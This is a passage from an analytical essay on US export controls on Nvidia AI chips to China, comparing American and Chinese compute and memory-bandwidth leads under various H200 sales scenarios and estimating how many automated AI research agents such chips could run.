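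*中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026), an article in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that these cards are mainly for inference and perform about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which has a memory bandwidth of almost 1.4 TB per second. If Nvidia fills 5 to 10 percent of the six million orders, China will get 300,000 to 600,000 cards, with the combined bandwidth of 87,000 to 175,000 H200s. That would match or exceed the bandwidth of the H200s sold by October, and the card sales would not depend on the Commerce Department. The cards would be less convenient for very large models, which have to be spread over many chips. Commercial shipments will not begin until the first quarter of 2027.

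Most of China's RTX PRO 5500 orders will go unfilled because of a supply shortage, not because of the export limits Nvidia complains about in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). BNN Bloomberg reports that Nvidia may be able to make no more than three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, and Kwon attributes the shortage partly to Nvidia reserving much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC for its newest chips, the Rubin generation. Sales to China can therefore compete with sales to Americans. IFP makes the same point about the H200, which uses much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity as Blackwell.

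### IFP's scenarios for the American lead

IFP's December 2025 report estimated the effect of unlimited H200 sales by comparing the AI computing power that the United States and China would each get from chips made in 2026. The comparison excluded computing power they already owned. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, it would get 1.2 to 6.7 times as much, according to the report's summary.

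IFP argues that if AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, a strong lead in total inference compute could be the key to a larger lead in AI capabilities.

The ranges depend partly on the number format used. A B300 does three times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. The H200 and Huawei's chips get no such speedup because they cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers. The baseline lead is 21-fold if American companies use 8-bit numbers and 49-fold if they make full use of 4-bit ones. The rest of the variation comes from nine scenarios with different levels of Chinese demand.

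IFP's figures are slightly inconsistent. The body of the report gives 4.0 to 1.3 times for one format and 6.7 to 2.1 times for the other, so the overall range should end at 1.3 instead of the summary's 1.2. The body also describes both ranges as assuming that American companies use 4-bit numbers, but the lower range must be the 8-bit one, since 4-bit calculation favours the United States.

The assumptions behind these figures matter more than the mismatch:

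- Chinese companies spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on the B30A, the weakened Blackwell chip that Trump refused to sell. The money buys 70 percent as much computing power.
- The Chinese government adds up to $15 billion in subsidies.
- Chinese buyers also smuggle in some Blackwell chips.
- If manufacturers cannot expand production, making H200s for China reduces the supply of Blackwell chips to the United States and its allies.

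IFP overstates the effect of exports because its export scenarios include smuggling and its baseline does not. Part of the fall from 21 times to 4 times or less therefore comes from smuggled chips. The export scenarios also have no limit on quantity, although the January 2026 rule sets one, and IFP assumes that Beijing lets companies buy what they want.

### The lead in memory bandwidth

IFP measured processing speed, which is the better measure for training. A simple calculation can show the effect of using memory bandwidth instead. Suppose that Nvidia makes 6.75 million AI chips for American customers in 2026, all of them B300s. McGuire assumes the same number for Nvidia's total output. Suppose also that Huawei makes one million chips, all Ascend 910Cs, and that China gets no other AI chips except H200s.

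| H200s sold to China | American lead in 8-bit processing speed | American lead in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 times | 16.9 times |
| 96,000 (Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026) | 20.0 times | 14.8 times |
| 600,000 (the reported stock in Hong Kong) | 12.6 times | 8.9 times |
| 900,000 (roughly what the volume limit allows) | 10.3 times | 7.2 times |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario for 2026) | 4.5 times | 3.1 times |

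The first and last figures for processing speed are close to IFP's 21 and 4.0, so the calculation reasonably approximates the 8-bit version of its forecast. The American lead is between a quarter and a third smaller in memory bandwidth than in processing speed. The H200 is closer to the B300 in bandwidth than in processing speed, so a Chinese buyer of H200s is at less of a disadvantage when generating long texts.

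Rubin could reverse this. McGuire assumes that a new chip makes up a fifth of Nvidia's chips in its first year. If Rubin did so, with its 22 TB per second, the American lead in bandwidth without exports would rise from 16.9 to 22.8 times. The calculation leaves out chips from Google and Amazon, which would increase the lead, and counts all of Nvidia's other customers as American, which exaggerates it. Listed speeds also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

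The sales so far have reduced the lead by only about a tenth on either measure. McGuire's three million H200s would have given China in one year more computing power than it could otherwise make until at least 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October came to about 3 percent of that number.

### Converting shipments into workers

The earlier estimates of 2 to 22 workers per H20 and 3 to 28 per H200 allow a rough conversion from chips to automated researchers. The last column covers agents that read ten tokens of new material for every token they write.

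| Chips | Workers if agents mostly write | Workers if agents mostly read |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million H20s, on order in early 2025 | 3 to 29 million | 0.5 to 5 million |
| 900,000 H200s, roughly the permitted number | 2.5 to 25 million | 1.3 to 13 million |
| 600,000 H200s, reportedly in Hong Kong | 1.7 to 17 million | 0.9 to 9 million |
| 96,000 H200s, Nvidia's licensed sales | 0.3 to 2.7 million | 0.1 to 1.4 million |

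These figures are upper limits because they assume that every chip runs research agents all day, when most would serve customers or train models. Dean expected the leading American company to use 6 percent of its chips for research agents. If Chinese buyers used the same share, the 900,000 permitted H200s would support between 150,000 and 1.5 million workers, and the 96,000 sold would support between 16,000 and 160,000. Even 16,000 is more than the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000 in 2025. But these workers cannot do a researcher's whole job, and the companies would still need people to direct the agents, as well as chips to run their experiments.

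Most of the 1.3 million H20s on order in early 2025 never arrived. IFP estimates that Nvidia made about 460,000 H20s in 2025, enough to fill just over a third of the orders, and one customer outside China took some of those. The halt in April 2025 therefore probably kept several hundred thousand H20s out of China. At the upper limit, those chips could have run between two and twenty million AI workers.

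But China already had a large stock of H20s. IFP estimates that about 1.46 million had been made by the end of 2025, and nearly all were for the Chinese market. In the idealised calculation for long texts, the 96,000 H200s add about 9 percent to the number of tokens these H20s can generate. They add about 46 percent to the H20s' processing speed. So far, then, the H200 sales have increased China's capacity to run experiments more than its capacity to run the researchers who propose them.

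### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad, which for running agents is nearly as good as owning them. The US government can cut off access to rented chips more easily than to chips already sold, so renting leaves these companies more dependent on the United States than buying does.

Jefferies forecasts that the November 2026 rule on remote access could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue in a year. If a B300's sale price exceeds that of a $25,000 H200 by the same ratio as IFP's rental prices for the two chips, it would be about $45,000. At that price, the lost sales would be about 1 to 1.4 million Blackwell chips. By the same method as before, a B300 supports 5 to 50 workers, so these chips could run roughly 5 to 70 million workers, at least twice as many as all 900,000 permitted H200s.

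This is a loose estimate. Some of Nvidia's revenue comes from networking equipment, and the chips would also have served ordinary customers. Data centres might also find other tenants and buy the chips anyway. But the estimate suggests that the rule on remote access could affect how many researchers China can run more than any decision so far about the H200.

The rule does not cover arrangements below its threshold of about 760 H200s per data centre. That many chips are enough to run between 2,000 and 21,000 AI workers, and they can work at many sites at once. How well the rule limits inference will therefore depend on how strictly BIS treats a company that rents from several data centres.

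### Whether efficiency can make up for fewer chips

All these comparisons assume that both countries get the same work out of the same chip. In Somala's hypothetical example they do not, and China's thirtyfold lead in efficiency outweighs having a fifteenth of the hardware:

Relative inference = relative hardware × relative efficiency = 1/15 × 30 = 2

The arithmetic is right, but Somala inferred the thirtyfold figure from prices, which are a poor measure of how much chip time a company uses. Suppose an American company charges $30 for a million tokens that cost it $6 to produce, while a Chinese company charges $1 and breaks even. The cost gap is then only sixfold, despite the thirtyfold price gap. With a fifteenth of the hardware, China would do 40 percent as much inference as the United States instead of twice as much. A cheaper model might also need more tokens to finish the same task,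 which would reduce its advantage further.

A large lead in efficiency would also be hard to keep. DeepSeek has published many of its methods, so American developers can use them too. One is the compressed cache, which raised the H200's output fivefold in the earlier calculation but did not raise the H20's. It would therefore have helped American owners of H100s and H200s more than Chinese owners of H20s. American companies publish less, so useful ideas may well pass mainly from China to the United States, which has more chips.

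The speed of past improvements suggests how long a lead a developer would need. If efficiency explained all of the roughly tenfold fall in token prices that Epoch AI found over the 23 months to March 2025, a developer six months ahead would be 1.8 times as efficient as its rivals, and one a year ahead would be 3.3 times as efficient. A developer would need a lead of almost three years to be thirty times as efficient, and more than two years just to make up for having one-fifteenth of its rivals' hardware.

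A weaker version of Somala's point is more plausible. Shared efficiency improvements let both countries run more automated researchers, although the ratio between them stays the same. If a laboratory eventually has more of these researchers than it can supply with experiments, a rival with several times as many may gain little from the extra ones. Efficiency would then make the hardware gap matter less without giving China a lead.

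### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei argued that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips, so China's access to chips would determine whether it had such systems at about the same time as the United States. If only the United States and its allies had them, he wrote, they could use AI to make better AI and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

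The last step assumes that the gains from automated research compound, and the evidence for that is weak. If the gains do not compound, restricting chips would still slow China for as long as the shortage lasts, but there would be less reason to expect a permanent advantage.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It competes with Chinese developers, some of which give their models away, and tighter controls make it harder for those developers to train new models and serve customers. Anthropic also needs memory and manufacturing capacity that Chinese orders would help use up. IFP notes that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, so losing the Chinese market hurts Nvidia much more than it hurts Anthropic. Nvidia has the opposite interest, which is at least as large, because it earns money on every chip it is allowed to sell.
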